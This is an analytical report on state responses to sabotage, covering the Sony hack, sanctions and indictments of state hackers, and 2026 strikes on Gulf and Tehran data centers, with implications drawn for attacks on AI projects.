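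In September 2018, the Justice Department made more of the evidence public when it unsealed a criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. FBI agents had used about 100 search warrants to examine about 1,000 email and social media accounts. Someone at a North Korean internet address had probed a Sony website on September 22, 2014, two months before the attack. That month, people using a group of linked accounts had also researched Sony and the film's actors. Some of these accounts were connected to Park, and someone had logged in to several from North Korea.

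The US Department of Justice also linked the malware and accounts to the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and to the WannaCry attack, which spread to computers around the world in 2017. These links make it much less likely that a disgruntled employee was responsible, because a former Sony employee would have had no obvious reason to rob a bank in Bangladesh. No court has tried Park on the charges. The case that the hackers worked for North Korea is stronger than the case against him personally, because other people apparently used the accounts too.

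A government responding to sabotage of an AI project would probably find it harder to identify the attacker than the US did in the Sony case. North Korea had protested about the film for months, and the hackers eventually made a public demand. A state that sabotaged a training run to gain time wouldn't need to demand anything. The NSA's earlier access to North Korean networks also helped, and it might not have the same access to every possible saboteur. The US government reached a conclusion in less than a month but took almost four years to publish detailed evidence. If allies insisted on seeing such evidence before joining in retaliation for AI sabotage, a similar delay could last until the AI race was over.

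### President Obama's response

Levine, Thomas and Cloherty (2014), in *Sony Hacking*, noted that publicly accusing a foreign government of a cyberattack was rare at the time. On the day of the FBI's announcement, President Obama promised to respond "proportionally", at a time and in a manner of his choosing. He also said that Sony had made a mistake in canceling the film's release. In a CNN interview broadcast two days later, he called the attack very costly "cyber vandalism" rather than an act of war.

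That description made a military response less likely. Senator John McCain objected, calling the attack a new form of warfare. The FBI also used harsher language than the president. It said North Korea's conduct was outside "the bounds of acceptable state behavior" and that the attempt to coerce a company set the attack apart from other intrusions. Obama's milder term left the attack's legal classification open and let him respond without promising to treat the next such attack as war.

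On December 22, three days after Obama's promise, North Korea lost its connection to the internet for more than nine hours. It blamed the United States. American officials would not say publicly whether they had caused the outage, and a State Department spokeswoman said that parts of the American response might not be visible. In March 2015, Michael McCaul, the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, indicated that the outage was retaliation for the Sony attack.

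There is also evidence against American involvement. When the White House announced sanctions in January, it called them the first part of its response, which would be misleading if the outage had been American retaliation. According to Kaplan's book, the US government had nothing to do with the outage. Many hackers could have overloaded North Korea's connection, because the country had only 1,024 internet addresses, all of which relied on one Chinese provider. The outage may also have been a technical failure. Kaplan also describes a White House debate over whether to deny responsibility. Some officials feared that after one denial, people would assume the United States was guilty whenever it didn't issue another.

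The outage was probably not American retaliation, but this remains unproven. The United States may have responded in some other way that never became public. If it did, outsiders can't say whether the response damaged anything or whether North Korea understood the reason for it.

A government that promises to retaliate for sabotage of an AI project could face the same problem. If a data center in the accused state had an accidental cooling failure a few days after the promise, that state might well suspect retaliation, and a denial would do little to convince it otherwise. It could then counterattack for something the government hadn't done. North Korea had little ability to escalate in 2014, but a state with large AI companies and a strong military might have much more.

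On January 2, 2015, 39 days after the attack, Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on agencies and officials of the North Korean government and ruling party. The Treasury immediately applied it to three organizations, including the country's main intelligence agency, and to ten individuals, whom officials did not claim had taken part in the attack. The three organizations were already under American sanctions, so the immediate economic effect was probably small. Still, the order openly connected a penalty to the attack, more clearly than a covert operation could have. American prosecutors brought their criminal charges years later.

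### What kind of precedent it is

The US Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* describes the attack as retaliation for the film *The Interview*. It was not retaliation in kind, because Sony Pictures had made a film that offended North Korea and had not damaged any North Korean computers. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether a state that suffers sabotage will attack the same kind of target in return.

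The Sony attack supports the claim that a government may attack a private company over a dispute with that company's home state. Sony Pictures had no military role, but North Korea called its film *The Interview* an American provocation and had demanded that the US government ban it. A government that makes little distinction between companies and the state at home may believe that Washington has some control over a film studio. It might be even more likely to believe this about an AI laboratory that works with the US military.

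North Korea saw Sony as a party to the dispute because Sony had made the film. The hackers addressed most of their demands to Sony, which was able to meet them. The American banks that Iran apparently attacked in 2012 had much less to do with the dispute that led to those attacks. The Sony attack was partly punishment of the United States and partly an attempt to force Sony to withdraw the film.

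North Korea's attempt to suppress the film mostly failed, because people could watch it by Christmas. Releasing the film was arguably the most effective American response, since it denied North Korea what it wanted and damaged nothing. An AI laboratory could largely achieve the same result by resuming a sabotaged training run from a saved copy, provided the delay was short.

### No North Korean Sony to attack

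The United States could hardly have retaliated in kind, because North Korea had no comparable private company. The state ran the film industry, and wiping a state studio's computers would have cost the country far less than Sony lost. Sony lost the data on 4,099 machines, about four times the number of North Korea's internet addresses. The small number of addresses suggests how little of the country's economy was online, though it doesn't show how many computers the country had, because one address can serve many.

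The nearest equivalent may have been Park's employer, Chosun Expo. Some of its programmers did ordinary work for foreign customers, but according to the complaint, the company was a front for the North Korean government with links to military intelligence. Park and other employees had worked from the Chinese city of Dalian, so an attack on the company could have hit computers in China and damaged the work of innocent customers. The United States sanctioned Park and Chosun Expo in 2018.

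The Obama administration could have attacked North Korean government or military networks, but that would not have been retaliation in kind, and North Korea might have seen it as preparation for war. Such an attack might also have exposed the NSA's access to those networks, which had apparently helped identify the hackers. Although the United States had far more capable hackers than North Korea, it also had much more private property that an enemy could damage.

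A state with few AI projects would have a similar advantage, since the threat of retaliation in kind wouldn't deter it. The US government would have to threaten something else that the state valued, or make American clusters harder to damage. Threatening sanctions might not achieve much if the state was already under heavy ones, as North Korea was. A rival with large clusters could also exploit this by encouraging a partner without any to carry out the attack.

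The argument applies less to China, which has large AI companies and clusters that the United States could attack in return. An American threat to retaliate in kind would therefore be more believable against China than against North Korea.

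## What indictments and sanctions have achieved

After the Sony attack, the United States imposed sanctions within weeks and filed criminal charges almost four years later. It has also used both against hackers working for China, Russia and Iran. If sanctions and charges work, a government whose AI project has been sabotaged has less reason to strike back. But they have rarely stopped the hackers named in them. Chinese theft of American trade secrets did fall sharply in the two years after the first charges against Chinese hackers, but several other things could explain that.

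### How the measures work

An indictment is a formal accusation of a crime. In an American federal case, prosecutors have to persuade a grand jury of 16 to 23 citizens that they have probable cause to accuse someone, which is much easier than proving guilt at a trial. But prosecutors usually avoid charges they couldn't prove later, so they need evidence they are willing to show in public.

In May 2014 the United States brought its first charges against state hackers, accusing five officers of Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, the officers stole from five companies and a labor union. One allegedly took designs for nuclear plant pipes from Westinghouse while it was negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company. Another allegedly took SolarWorld's cash flow figures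 and its lawyers' advice about a trade dispute. Publishing this much detail makes an accusation easier for other governments to believe, but it also shows the attacker what investigators found.

Sanctions need less evidence than prosecutions. The US Treasury can rely on secret intelligence and doesn't have to convince a jury, which is partly why sanctions can come years before charges. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that lets the Treasury put foreign hackers and their backers on a sanctions list. Americans must freeze any property they hold that belongs to listed people, and may not do business with them. The owners keep legal title but can't sell or use the property. The freeze extends to companies at least half owned by listed people. Many foreign banks also turn listed people away, because they don't want to lose access to the American financial system.

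In a joint attribution, several governments together blame the same attacker. For example, iTnews' *ASD joins seven-nation alert as US seizes Chinese hacking firm's tools* reports that in October 2026, agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and Spain joined American ones in a warning about the Beijing company Integrity Technology Group. Australia took part although the warning did not list it among the places where the hackers had found victims. Joint statements make it harder for the accused state to dismiss the claim as one rival's propaganda, and they give other governments grounds for sanctions. They don't always strengthen the evidence, because seven governments may all be relying on the same American intelligence.

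American officials have also come to favor court-approved technical disruption. In August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized the internet domains of two hacking platforms, which a company in Nanjing allegedly ran for Chinese state hackers. A senior official called this "going on the offensive". The seizures cut hackers off from some of their tools but did not damage any Chinese company's own computers, so they fall well short of retaliation in kind.

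### Nine campaigns and the responses to them

NotPetya did the most damage of the campaigns in the table. Russian military intelligence released this malware in Ukraine in 2017, and it spread to companies around the world, destroying their data. American officials later put the total losses at about $10 billion. In the SolarWinds campaign, Russia's foreign intelligence service used a Texas software company's updates to spy on American agencies and businesses. In the Microsoft Exchange campaign, hackers working for China broke into email servers in many countries.

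Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon are Microsoft's names for two groups of Chinese hackers. Salt Typhoon spied on telephone companies and their customers. Volt Typhoon got into American power, water and transport networks, and US officials believe it was preparing to disrupt them in a war.

| Campaign | Date | First official response | Later measures | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese army hackers | 2006–2014 | Pentagon accusation in May 2013, charges in May 2014 | Threat of sanctions and a US-China agreement, 2015 | No known arrests of the five; commercial hacking fell |
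| US banks | December 2011 to May 2013 | Charges in March 2016, almost three years after the main attacks ended | Sanctions, 2017 | No known arrests; the attacks had already stopped |
| Sony | November 2014 | FBI blamed North Korea after 25 days; sanctions after 39 | Charges, 2018 | No known arrest; US prosecutors link the same hackers to later attacks |
| WannaCry | May 2017 | US blamed North Korea after seven months | Charges and sanctions, 2018 | North Korean hackers went on to steal large sums in cryptocurrency |
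| NotPetya | June 2017 | Britain and the US blamed Russia after more than seven months | Sanctions, 2018; charges against six officers, 2020 | No known arrests; further Russian attacks on Ukraine |
| SolarWinds | Discovered December 2020 | US called Russia the likely source after three weeks | Sanctions and expulsion of ten diplomats, April 2021 | The same Russian service later broke into Microsoft's email |
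| Microsoft Exchange | Disclosed March 2021 | US and allies blamed China after four months | Charges, July 2025 | One suspect extradited in April 2026, one at large |
| Volt Typhoon | Disclosed May 2023 | US and allies blamed China immediately | Removal of malware from hijacked routers, January 2024 | Hackers tried to rebuild the network of routers |
| Salt Typhoon | Disclosed autumn 2024 | US blamed China within about two months | Sanctions on a contractor, January 2025 | US reportedly halted wider sanctions in December 2025 |

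Governments now name a culprit faster than they did in 2017, but punishment still takes months. The United States took four months to impose sanctions over SolarWinds. If AI rivals are only about six months apart, a saboteur could use most of the time it gained before a response that slow arrived.

The delay is also longer than the table shows, because the table counts from the day someone noticed the attack. Hackers had used the Nanjing company's tools since at least 2018, according to ABP Live's *US Disrupts Chinese Hacking Operation Targeting Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve*. They broke into three Energy Department laboratories in September 2024 and were still trying to enter the Senate's network in March 2026. An AI developer would, however, notice a failed training run sooner than a quiet theft.

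### Who was arrested and who carried on

Prosecutors have charged more than 20 people over these nine campaigns, but only Xu Zewei seems to have appeared in an American court. The Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* alleges that he worked for a private company in Shanghai and took orders from China's Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence agency. He allegedly stole COVID-19 research from American universities in 2020 and then took part in the Microsoft Exchange attacks. Italian police arrested him in Milan in July 2025. No court has convicted Xu, and The Record's *Italy extradites alleged Chinese state hacker to US* reports that he denies working for the Chinese government.

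Xu was arrested only because he traveled to a country willing to extradite him. Contractors and business people are more likely than soldiers to make such a trip. Prosecutors charged Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, in August 2014 with helping to steal military aircraft designs, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. The five army officers charged three months before him could avoid trial by staying in China. Members of a military unit that sabotaged an AI project could also avoid trial by staying in their own country, though they would lose the chance to travel or work abroad.

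A company that does business abroad has more to lose. The Korea Times' *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (2026) reports that a jury in Brooklyn convicted the Chinese telecom company Huawei in November 2026 on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud, but acquitted it of racketeering, the most serious charge. Huawei plans to appeal and could have to pay billions of dollars. Prosecutors could bring a similar case against an AI company that used stolen model weights, although the Huawei case wasn't about hacking. Such a case could take years. Prosecutors first announced the charges against Huawei in early 2019, and the judge won't sentence the company until September 2027. Huawei kept growing in the meantime despite American restrictions.

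Integrity Technology Group is a good test of whether milder measures prevent repeat attacks, because the United States used several of them against it. In September 2024 the FBI dismantled a network of more than 200,000 hijacked devices that investigators linked to the company. The Treasury imposed sanctions on it in January 2025, and Britain did the same that December. But tools linked to the company stayed online, according to The Tribune's *US disrupts Chinese-linked hacking network, seizes 7 domains*, and the FBI seized more of its domains in October 2026. Prosecutors had announced no charges by then.

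The company denies the allegations. Zhang (2026) reports in *US Seizes 7 Domains Used by China-Linked Hackers to Target Critical Infrastructure* that it also told investors it had no business or assets in the United States. If that is true, the American sanctions froze nothing. The measures clearly didn't put the company out of business, but they may have slowed its work or scared off foreign customers, and nobody can say how much hacking it would have done without them.

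### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

The best evidence that lawful pressure can change a state's behavior comes from China's theft of business secrets. In September 2015 the Obama administration was preparing to use its new sanctions order for the first time, against Chinese companies and individuals. Fortune (2015) reported that Meng Jianzhu, a senior Chinese security official, came to Washington for talks with the secretary of state and the national security adviser. On September 25, during President Xi Jinping's state visit, the two governments promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage.

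Less than a year later, Chinese hacking had fallen steeply. The American security company FireEye counted more than 70 intrusions by Chinese groups in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Comparing single months can exaggerate a trend, but the number of active groups had also fallen to 13, from between 60 and 70 in 2013. FireEye sold protection against these hackers, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate the decline. In *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters article published by Fortune, security executives and government advisers said that China seemed to be keeping its promise.

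However, the agreement can't have started the decline. In FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), which covers 262 intrusions by 72 groups, the drop begins in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made their promise. Intrusions fell further just before Xi's visit, perhaps because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment.

The timing fits the indictment of the five army officers in May 2014 better. FireEye thinks American pressure probably contributed, but also gives other reasons. Xi was bringing the army's hackers under central control, and his campaign against corruption made it riskier for officers to use state computers for private business. Security researchers had also been exposing Chinese hackers since early 2013. These all happened at about the same time, so the data can't show how much the charges or the threat of sanctions achieved.

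Some of the theft may have moved to places where FireEye was less likely to see it. The company relied on data from its own customers and products, so a group that hid better or attacked someone else would appear to have stopped. Gadgets 360 (2016) reported that a researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky saw a burst of new spying on Russia, India, Japan and South Korea by groups that used Chinese-language tools. One group had apparently stopped attacking the American energy industry to concentrate on Russian officials and diplomats.

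Other groups kept breaking into American companies. In early 2016 one of them returned to a US software company it had first entered in 2012 and looked at files on navigation technology. FireEye points out that such technology has both military and commercial uses, so outsiders can't easily tell whether stealing it would break the agreement. AI models also have both uses, so a government could say it stole a rival's model for national security even if its companies then used it to make money.

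By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. That December, prosecutors charged two men with working for the Ministry of State Security to steal from technology service companies and their customers, in a campaign that had continued into 2018. The case against Xu fits the same pattern, with private contractors doing work for the ministry that army officers had allegedly done before 2014. American pressure probably helped reduce commercial theft for a few years, but some of it later returned in a form harder to trace to the government.

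The agreement covered hacking to steal for profit and did not restrict other kinds of hacking, including sabotage. China could partly replace what it agreed to give up by spying more selectively. A state that expected sabotage to decide the AI race would give up much more by agreeing to stop it.

### Covert responses that became public

The public record may leave out the strongest American responses. The best-known examples come from 2019, when the United States blamed Iran for attacks on oil tankers in the Gulf. On June 20 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off missile strikes at the last moment, and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, attacked Iranian computers instead.

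American officials told reporters that the operation had wiped a database that Iran's Revolutionary Guard used to choose tankers to attack, and that Iran was still recovering two months later. They said it had reduced Iran's ability to attack ships covertly. In September drones and missiles hit Saudi oil facilities. The United States blamed Iran, which denied responsibility. Officials said another secret cyber operation followed the attack, aimed at Iran's ability to spread propaganda.

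These accounts come from unnamed officials who had reason to make the operations look successful. Even if they are accurate, the June attack didn't persuade Iran to stop using force in the region. It may have had a narrower benefit, since it let Trump respond without killing anyone, and Iran did not visibly escalate. Neither operation was retaliation in kind, because the United States answered physical attacks with cyberattacks on the Iranian state.

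Secret operations also make it hard to judge the effect of indictments and sanctions. If Chinese hackers stopped attacking a company soon after an indictment, the reason might have been an unannounced attack on their computers. And when sanctions appear to be the only response, the accused government may know of other, secret ones.

### How China answers

China first responded to the 2014 charges by summoning the American ambassador and suspending cooperation on cyber issues, according to *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* (Tandon, 2014). The United States therefore lost a way to talk to Beijing about hacking. Accusing Chinese officials of sabotaging an AI project could likewise endanger the new channel for AI incidents just when both governments needed it.

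Beijing has since begun to accuse the United States in similar terms. In September 2022 a Chinese agency said that the NSA had hacked Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research. The agency claimed to have traced 41 hacking tools to the NSA and identified 13 people, but it didn't explain how, according to TRT World's *Did the US hack China’s aeronautics, space research university?* (2022). A few months earlier, an American security analyst had noted that such Chinese accusations mostly contained old information.

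In 2025 the police in Harbin went further and named three alleged NSA employees on a wanted list. TRT World's *China puts three US nationals on wanted list over cyber espionage* reports that the police accused them of attacking the Asian Winter Games' computers and the province's energy, water and telecom networks. The notice works much like an American indictment of someone in China. The three are unlikely to face a Chinese court, but they would risk arrest if they visited China or a country that might hand them over.

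When the United States seized the Nanjing company's domains in August 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry responded by accusing the NSA of breaking into China's National Time Service Center and preparing to disrupt it. *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports the ministry's response. American officials make a similar accusation about Volt Typhoon. If the Chinese claim is true, both governments may have been preparing to sabotage each other's infrastructure while publicly exchanging charges and denials. The accusation against the NSA comes only from Chinese officials, who have an interest in making the two sides look alike.

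China can also put lawful pressure on Western technology companies. The day after the 2014 charges, Chinese media reported that the government had banned Microsoft's Windows 8 from its new computers, though the official explanation was that Microsoft had stopped supporting an older version. In May 2023 regulators barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron. Regulators opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia in December 2024 and another into Google in February 2025. The day the Google investigation opened, the commerce ministry put the American biotechnology company Illumina on its "unreliable entity list", which lets the ministry restrict a foreign company's trade and investment in China.

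China mostly used these measures in response to American tariffs and chip export limits, and it hasn't presented them as punishment for hacking charges. The measures show how China could respond if the United States imposed heavy sanctions over AI sabotage. Nvidia would have more to lose than OpenAI or Anthropic, which don't officially offer their models in China.

Economic pressure can also prevent a response. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the United States had halted planned sanctions on the Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon to protect a trade truce, according to NDTV's *US Halted Plans To Sanction Chinese Spy Agency To Maintain Trade Truce* (2025). Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) concluded that striking back at state hackers mattered less to the administration than its trade relations with Beijing. The Standard's *US China trade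 detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs* reports that the administration also shelved several limits on Chinese technology companies around that time.

### From stolen secrets to a wrecked AI project

Most of these cases involved spying. Governments tend to punish spying lightly because they do it too, and the systems spied on usually keep working. Destroying a leading AI company's computing cluster would be far more serious, and allies might agree to sanctions they would not impose over stolen emails. The poor results of freezing a few hackers' bank accounts therefore don't prove that cutting a country's AI companies off from foreign chips and customers would fail.

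NotPetya is a reason to doubt that the response would be so severe. It caused billions of dollars in damage to private companies, and the United States then sanctioned 19 people and five organizations, some of which were already under sanctions. Russia was mainly attacking Ukraine, though, and may not have meant to do so much harm elsewhere. Washington might react more strongly to an attack aimed at an American laboratory.

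The threat of sanctions may have worked better in 2015 because China could still avoid the penalty. It would be harder to tell whether a state was keeping a promise to stop sabotaging AI projects. FireEye could count break-ins at hundreds of organizations, but there are only a few frontier AI projects to watch.

Governments could at least shorten the delay by agreeing with their allies in advance which sanctions would follow an attack and how much evidence they would need. Each government would still have to impose the sanctions, even if that meant giving up a trade deal.

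## The strikes on data centers in the Iran war of 2026

Hackers did the damage in most of the earlier cases, but in 2026 states attacked data centers with drones and missiles. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centers in the Gulf the next day, and strikes on data centers in Tehran followed. Although both sides hit data centers, Iran mostly gave reasons other than retaliation in kind for its strikes, and the reasons for the strikes in Tehran are uncertain.

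### Dates, claims and denials

Much of the information about the strikes comes from parties with an interest in how they are perceived. Iran's Revolutionary Guard wants its strikes to seem successful, and Gulf governments want investors to feel safe. Amazon confirmed the damage in March but has said much less about individual attacks since then.

| Date (2026) | Event | Who says so | What is in doubt |
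|---|---|---|---|
| March 1–2 | Drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damage a third in Bahrain | Amazon; Iranian media claim the attack | The day of two of the hits, and whether Iran aimed at the Bahrain site |
| March 5 | Strikes on at least two data centers in Tehran | Press reports | The date and the attacker |
| March 11 | A missile hits a data center of Iran's Bank Sepah in Tehran | Press reports | Whether the United States or Israel fired it |
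| March 11 | List of American companies' sites in the Gulf and Israel as "new targets" | The Iranian news agency Tasnim | |
| March 31 | Threat against 18 American companies | The Guard | |
| April 1 | Strike on a Bahraini telecom site that hosts Amazon equipment | Iranian media; Bahrain confirms a hit | Whether Iran used drones or missiles |
| April 2 | Strike on an Oracle data center in Dubai | The Guard | Dubai denies it happened |
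| April 3 | Threat to destroy Stargate UAE, OpenAI's planned site in Abu Dhabi | A Guard general, on video | |
| April 5 | Strike on the data center of Sharif University in Tehran | The Iranian news agency Fars | Whether the attacker was the United States or Israel |
| July 21 | Cruise missiles hit Amazon's site in Bahrain | The Guard; CNN accepts the claim | How much new damage they did |
| November 29 | Threat to American data centers in the region | Iran's top security official | |

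A CNN article, which also ran as Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), dates the first attack on Amazon's site in Bahrain to April 30. This is probably a mistake, because Amazon had already reported damage in early March, and there was a ceasefire by April 9, when Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) appeared. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) gives April 30 as the date of Amazon's latest public update on the region, which CNN may have mistaken for the date of an attack.

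### The first strikes on Amazon

The sources differ by a day on when two of the three drone hits occurred. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defense institute, puts all three on the morning of March 1. W.Media's *Bank data center targetted in Iran* puts one UAE hit on March 1 and the other two hits on March 2. Amazon at first said only that "objects" had struck a building in the UAE. It described the direct hits late on March 2, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026), so W.Media may have dated the strikes by Amazon's announcements.

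Iran very likely meant to hit the two sites in the UAE. RUSI points out that Iranian strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise, and that these drones can easily hit something as large as a data center. Iran's intent in the first hit in Bahrain is less clear. Amazon said a drone had struck close to its facility, and RUSI says debris caused the damage. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* says it is unclear whether the drone narrowly missed the data center or hit another target nearby.

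According to *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026), Fars said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site deliberately. But Fars had an obvious reason to say so even if the hit was accidental. The later attacks in Bahrain suggest that Iran wanted to damage Amazon there, though they don't prove that it was trying to on March 1.

Iranian state television said the Guard had attacked the data centers "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Just Security's lawyers found it unclear how a drone strike could do that. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that Iranian media also claimed the US military ran AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude, on Amazon's servers for intelligence analysis and war simulations. This was the closest Iran's explanation came to AI, and the complaint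 was about the military's use of a finished model, not the development of a new one.

The military explanation for striking these particular data centers is weak. Just Security's lawyers found no public evidence that any country's forces were using them, which also bears on whether the strikes were lawful. They add that the US military generally requires its cloud contractors to keep its data inside the United States or on military property. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the sites.

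RUSI suggests that Iran may have expected other benefits. The strikes damaged the Gulf states' reputation as safe places to invest, hurt the kind of company that drives the American stock market, and made ordinary people in the region feel the war when their banking apps failed. Iran could have gained these benefits whether or not the servers held any military data.

The strikes were retaliation for the attack on Iran, but not in kind. Iran did not present them as a response to a strike on an Iranian data center. RUSI says the United States and Israel attacked Iran's digital infrastructure both physically and with cyberattacks, but it gives no dates, so some of these attacks may have come after March 1.

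### The strikes on data centers in Tehran

Early reports said at least two Tehran data centers were struck on March 5 in response to the attacks on Amazon. The Bank Sepah strike is better documented. Georgia Tech, citing The Jerusalem Post, dates it to March 11, while Asia Society places it about a week after the Amazon strikes, which would be a few days earlier. Some accounts may have merged separate strikes or given the same strike two dates.

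The sources also disagree about the attacker. Asia Society calls the Bank Sepah strike a joint US-Israeli one, while Georgia Tech says only that the missile apparently came from American or Israeli forces. Iranian state television blamed Israel for an attack on a bank branch in Tehran, which was probably the same strike. CNN writes that the United States attacked one Iranian data center. Bank Sepah and Sharif University each reportedly lost one, so CNN could be right if Israel hit the other.

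If American forces struck Tehran because Iran had struck Amazon, the strike was retaliation in kind. CNN said that the United States "responded" to the Gulf attacks, which supports this interpretation, although the word may describe only the order of events. Asia Society gives another reason for the strike, Bank Sepah's alleged ties to the Iranian military. The United States had earlier sanctioned the bank for financing Iran's defense ministry, according to FDD (2026), a Washington research institute. The United States was already bombing Tehran, so it might have hit the bank even if Iran had not attacked Amazon.

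If the purpose was to protect American data centers, it failed, because Iran struck Amazon's equipment in Bahrain again within weeks.

Iran only threatened to retaliate for the Bank Sepah strike, but the threat was more clearly in kind. A military spokesman said the enemy had left Iran free to target "economic centres and banks" belonging to the United States and Israel in the region. Iran threatened both countries, so it did not need to work out which of them had fired the missile.

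Iran's threat to retaliate for the attack on one of its banks soon extended beyond banks to much of the American technology industry in the region. The New Republic's *Iran to Target Tech Companies Like Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that Tasnim published its list of technology targets at about the same time and justified it by saying the conflict was becoming an "infrastructure war". The Center for Strategic and International Studies counted 29 technology facilities on Iran's list, in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, according to Small Wars Journal.

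### April

On March 31 the Guard named 18 American companies as targets, including Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. It accused technology companies of supporting military operations against Iran and warned their employees to leave their workplaces.

The next day Iran hit the headquarters of the telecom company Batelco in Hamala, Bahrain, a key site for Amazon's equipment. Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* (2026) attributes the strike to missiles, while the Financial Times, as cited by Georgia Tech, reported a drone. Bahrain confirmed the hit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai*. Dubai quickly denied the Guard's claim that it had struck Oracle's data center there.

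Iran had lost at least one data center by then, so the Batelco strike could have been partly retaliation in kind. But the Guard's public complaint was that the companies were helping its enemies fight, and it had attacked Amazon before the reported strikes on Tehran.

On April 3 the Guard threatened a specific AI project for the first time. Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari released a video with satellite images of Stargate UAE and promised its "complete and utter annihilation", according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Iran would attack the site if President Trump carried out his threat to bomb Iranian power plants and desalination facilities.

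This was a threat of retaliation, but an AI data center is a different kind of target from a power plant. Iran may have chosen Stargate because it was expensive, well known, within easy range and important to both Washington and Abu Dhabi. The site is also near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked. Iran had not carried out the threat by April 6, and the ceasefire that followed within days makes it hard to tell whether the threat influenced American decisions.

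Two days after the video, a strike hit the data center of Sharif University of Technology, one of Iran's most prestigious universities. The Turkish broadcaster A News relays a statement by Fars that the facility supported Iran's national AI platform and thousands of other digital services. It reports no casualties.

Of all the strikes, this one came closest to an attack on a state's AI project. It could have been a response to the threat against Stargate or to the Batelco strike, but A News reports no American or Israeli explanation. The attackers may have chosen the university for another reason, or may not have known what the data center did. The account comes from Iranian media, which had reason to emphasize the building's scientific work and omit any military use.

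### Missiles in July and threats in November

The two sides agreed on a 14-point ceasefire in June, but it soon collapsed. By July the United States was attacking Iran every night. On July 21 the Guard said it had destroyed Amazon's main data center in Bahrain with cruise missiles.

Amazon, Bahrain and the United States did not confirm the attack at the time, and TechSpot found no independent evidence for it. The Amazon status page couldn't show whether the attack had happened, because the Bahrain sites had already been offline for months. CNN later reported the attack as fact and wrote that satellite images showed extensive damage. The images make the claim more believable, but some of the damage could have come from the earlier strikes.

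Iran gave two reasons for the July attack. The Guard called it retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, in southwestern Iran, according to W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). According to a Telegram post cited by CNN, Iran hit the site again because Amazon provided cloud services for US military intelligence.

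Both reasons could be true, since Darkhovin could explain why Iran struck that week and the military contracts could explain why it chose Amazon. Neither reason makes the strike retaliation in kind, because a cloud data center is a different kind of target from a nuclear plant, and attacking an enemy's supplier is ordinary in wartime.

Iran renewed its threats in mid-October, when Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, warned that undersea cables, data centers and AI facilities in the region could become targets if fighting resumed. He valued them at more than $2 trillion, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *IA : l'Iran promet des surprises aux USA en cas de reprise* (2026). CNN gives the same figure for the AI-related investments that Gulf states have pledged to make with the United States, so Rezaei may have been counting unspent money.

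He repeated the threat in a CNN interview published on November 29. "The heart of the US economy is now right under our feet," he said, and predicted a crisis worse than that of 1929. IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026) reports that experts doubted this and expected the Gulf states to suffer more than the United States.

Rezaei's condition was again a resumption of the war, not an attack on Iranian data centers. It was also vague. According to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*, American forces had kept striking Iran from time to time and called these operations limited or defensive. Iran could treat the next strike as a new war, or ignore it as it had ignored others.

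### What Amazon's customers lost

Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, which are separate clusters of one or more data centers. If one zone fails, customers with copies in another can carry on. The March strikes impaired two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain, so customers who had spread their work across two zones could still lose both. According to Abuwasel, three large UAE banks reported outages, as did two payment companies, the data company Snowflake and the ride-hailing service Careem. Some of the affected businesses had little to do with the Middle East and hadn't known their work passed through it.

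Drones did only part of the damage. They started fires, the authorities cut the power, and the water used to fight the fires ruined more equipment.

In April a second zone failed in Bahrain and the whole region went offline. By mid-September more than 130 computing services were still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain, according to a Wall Street Journal article that also ran in Hindustan Times as *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Amazon had restored five in each place, or less than 4 percent.

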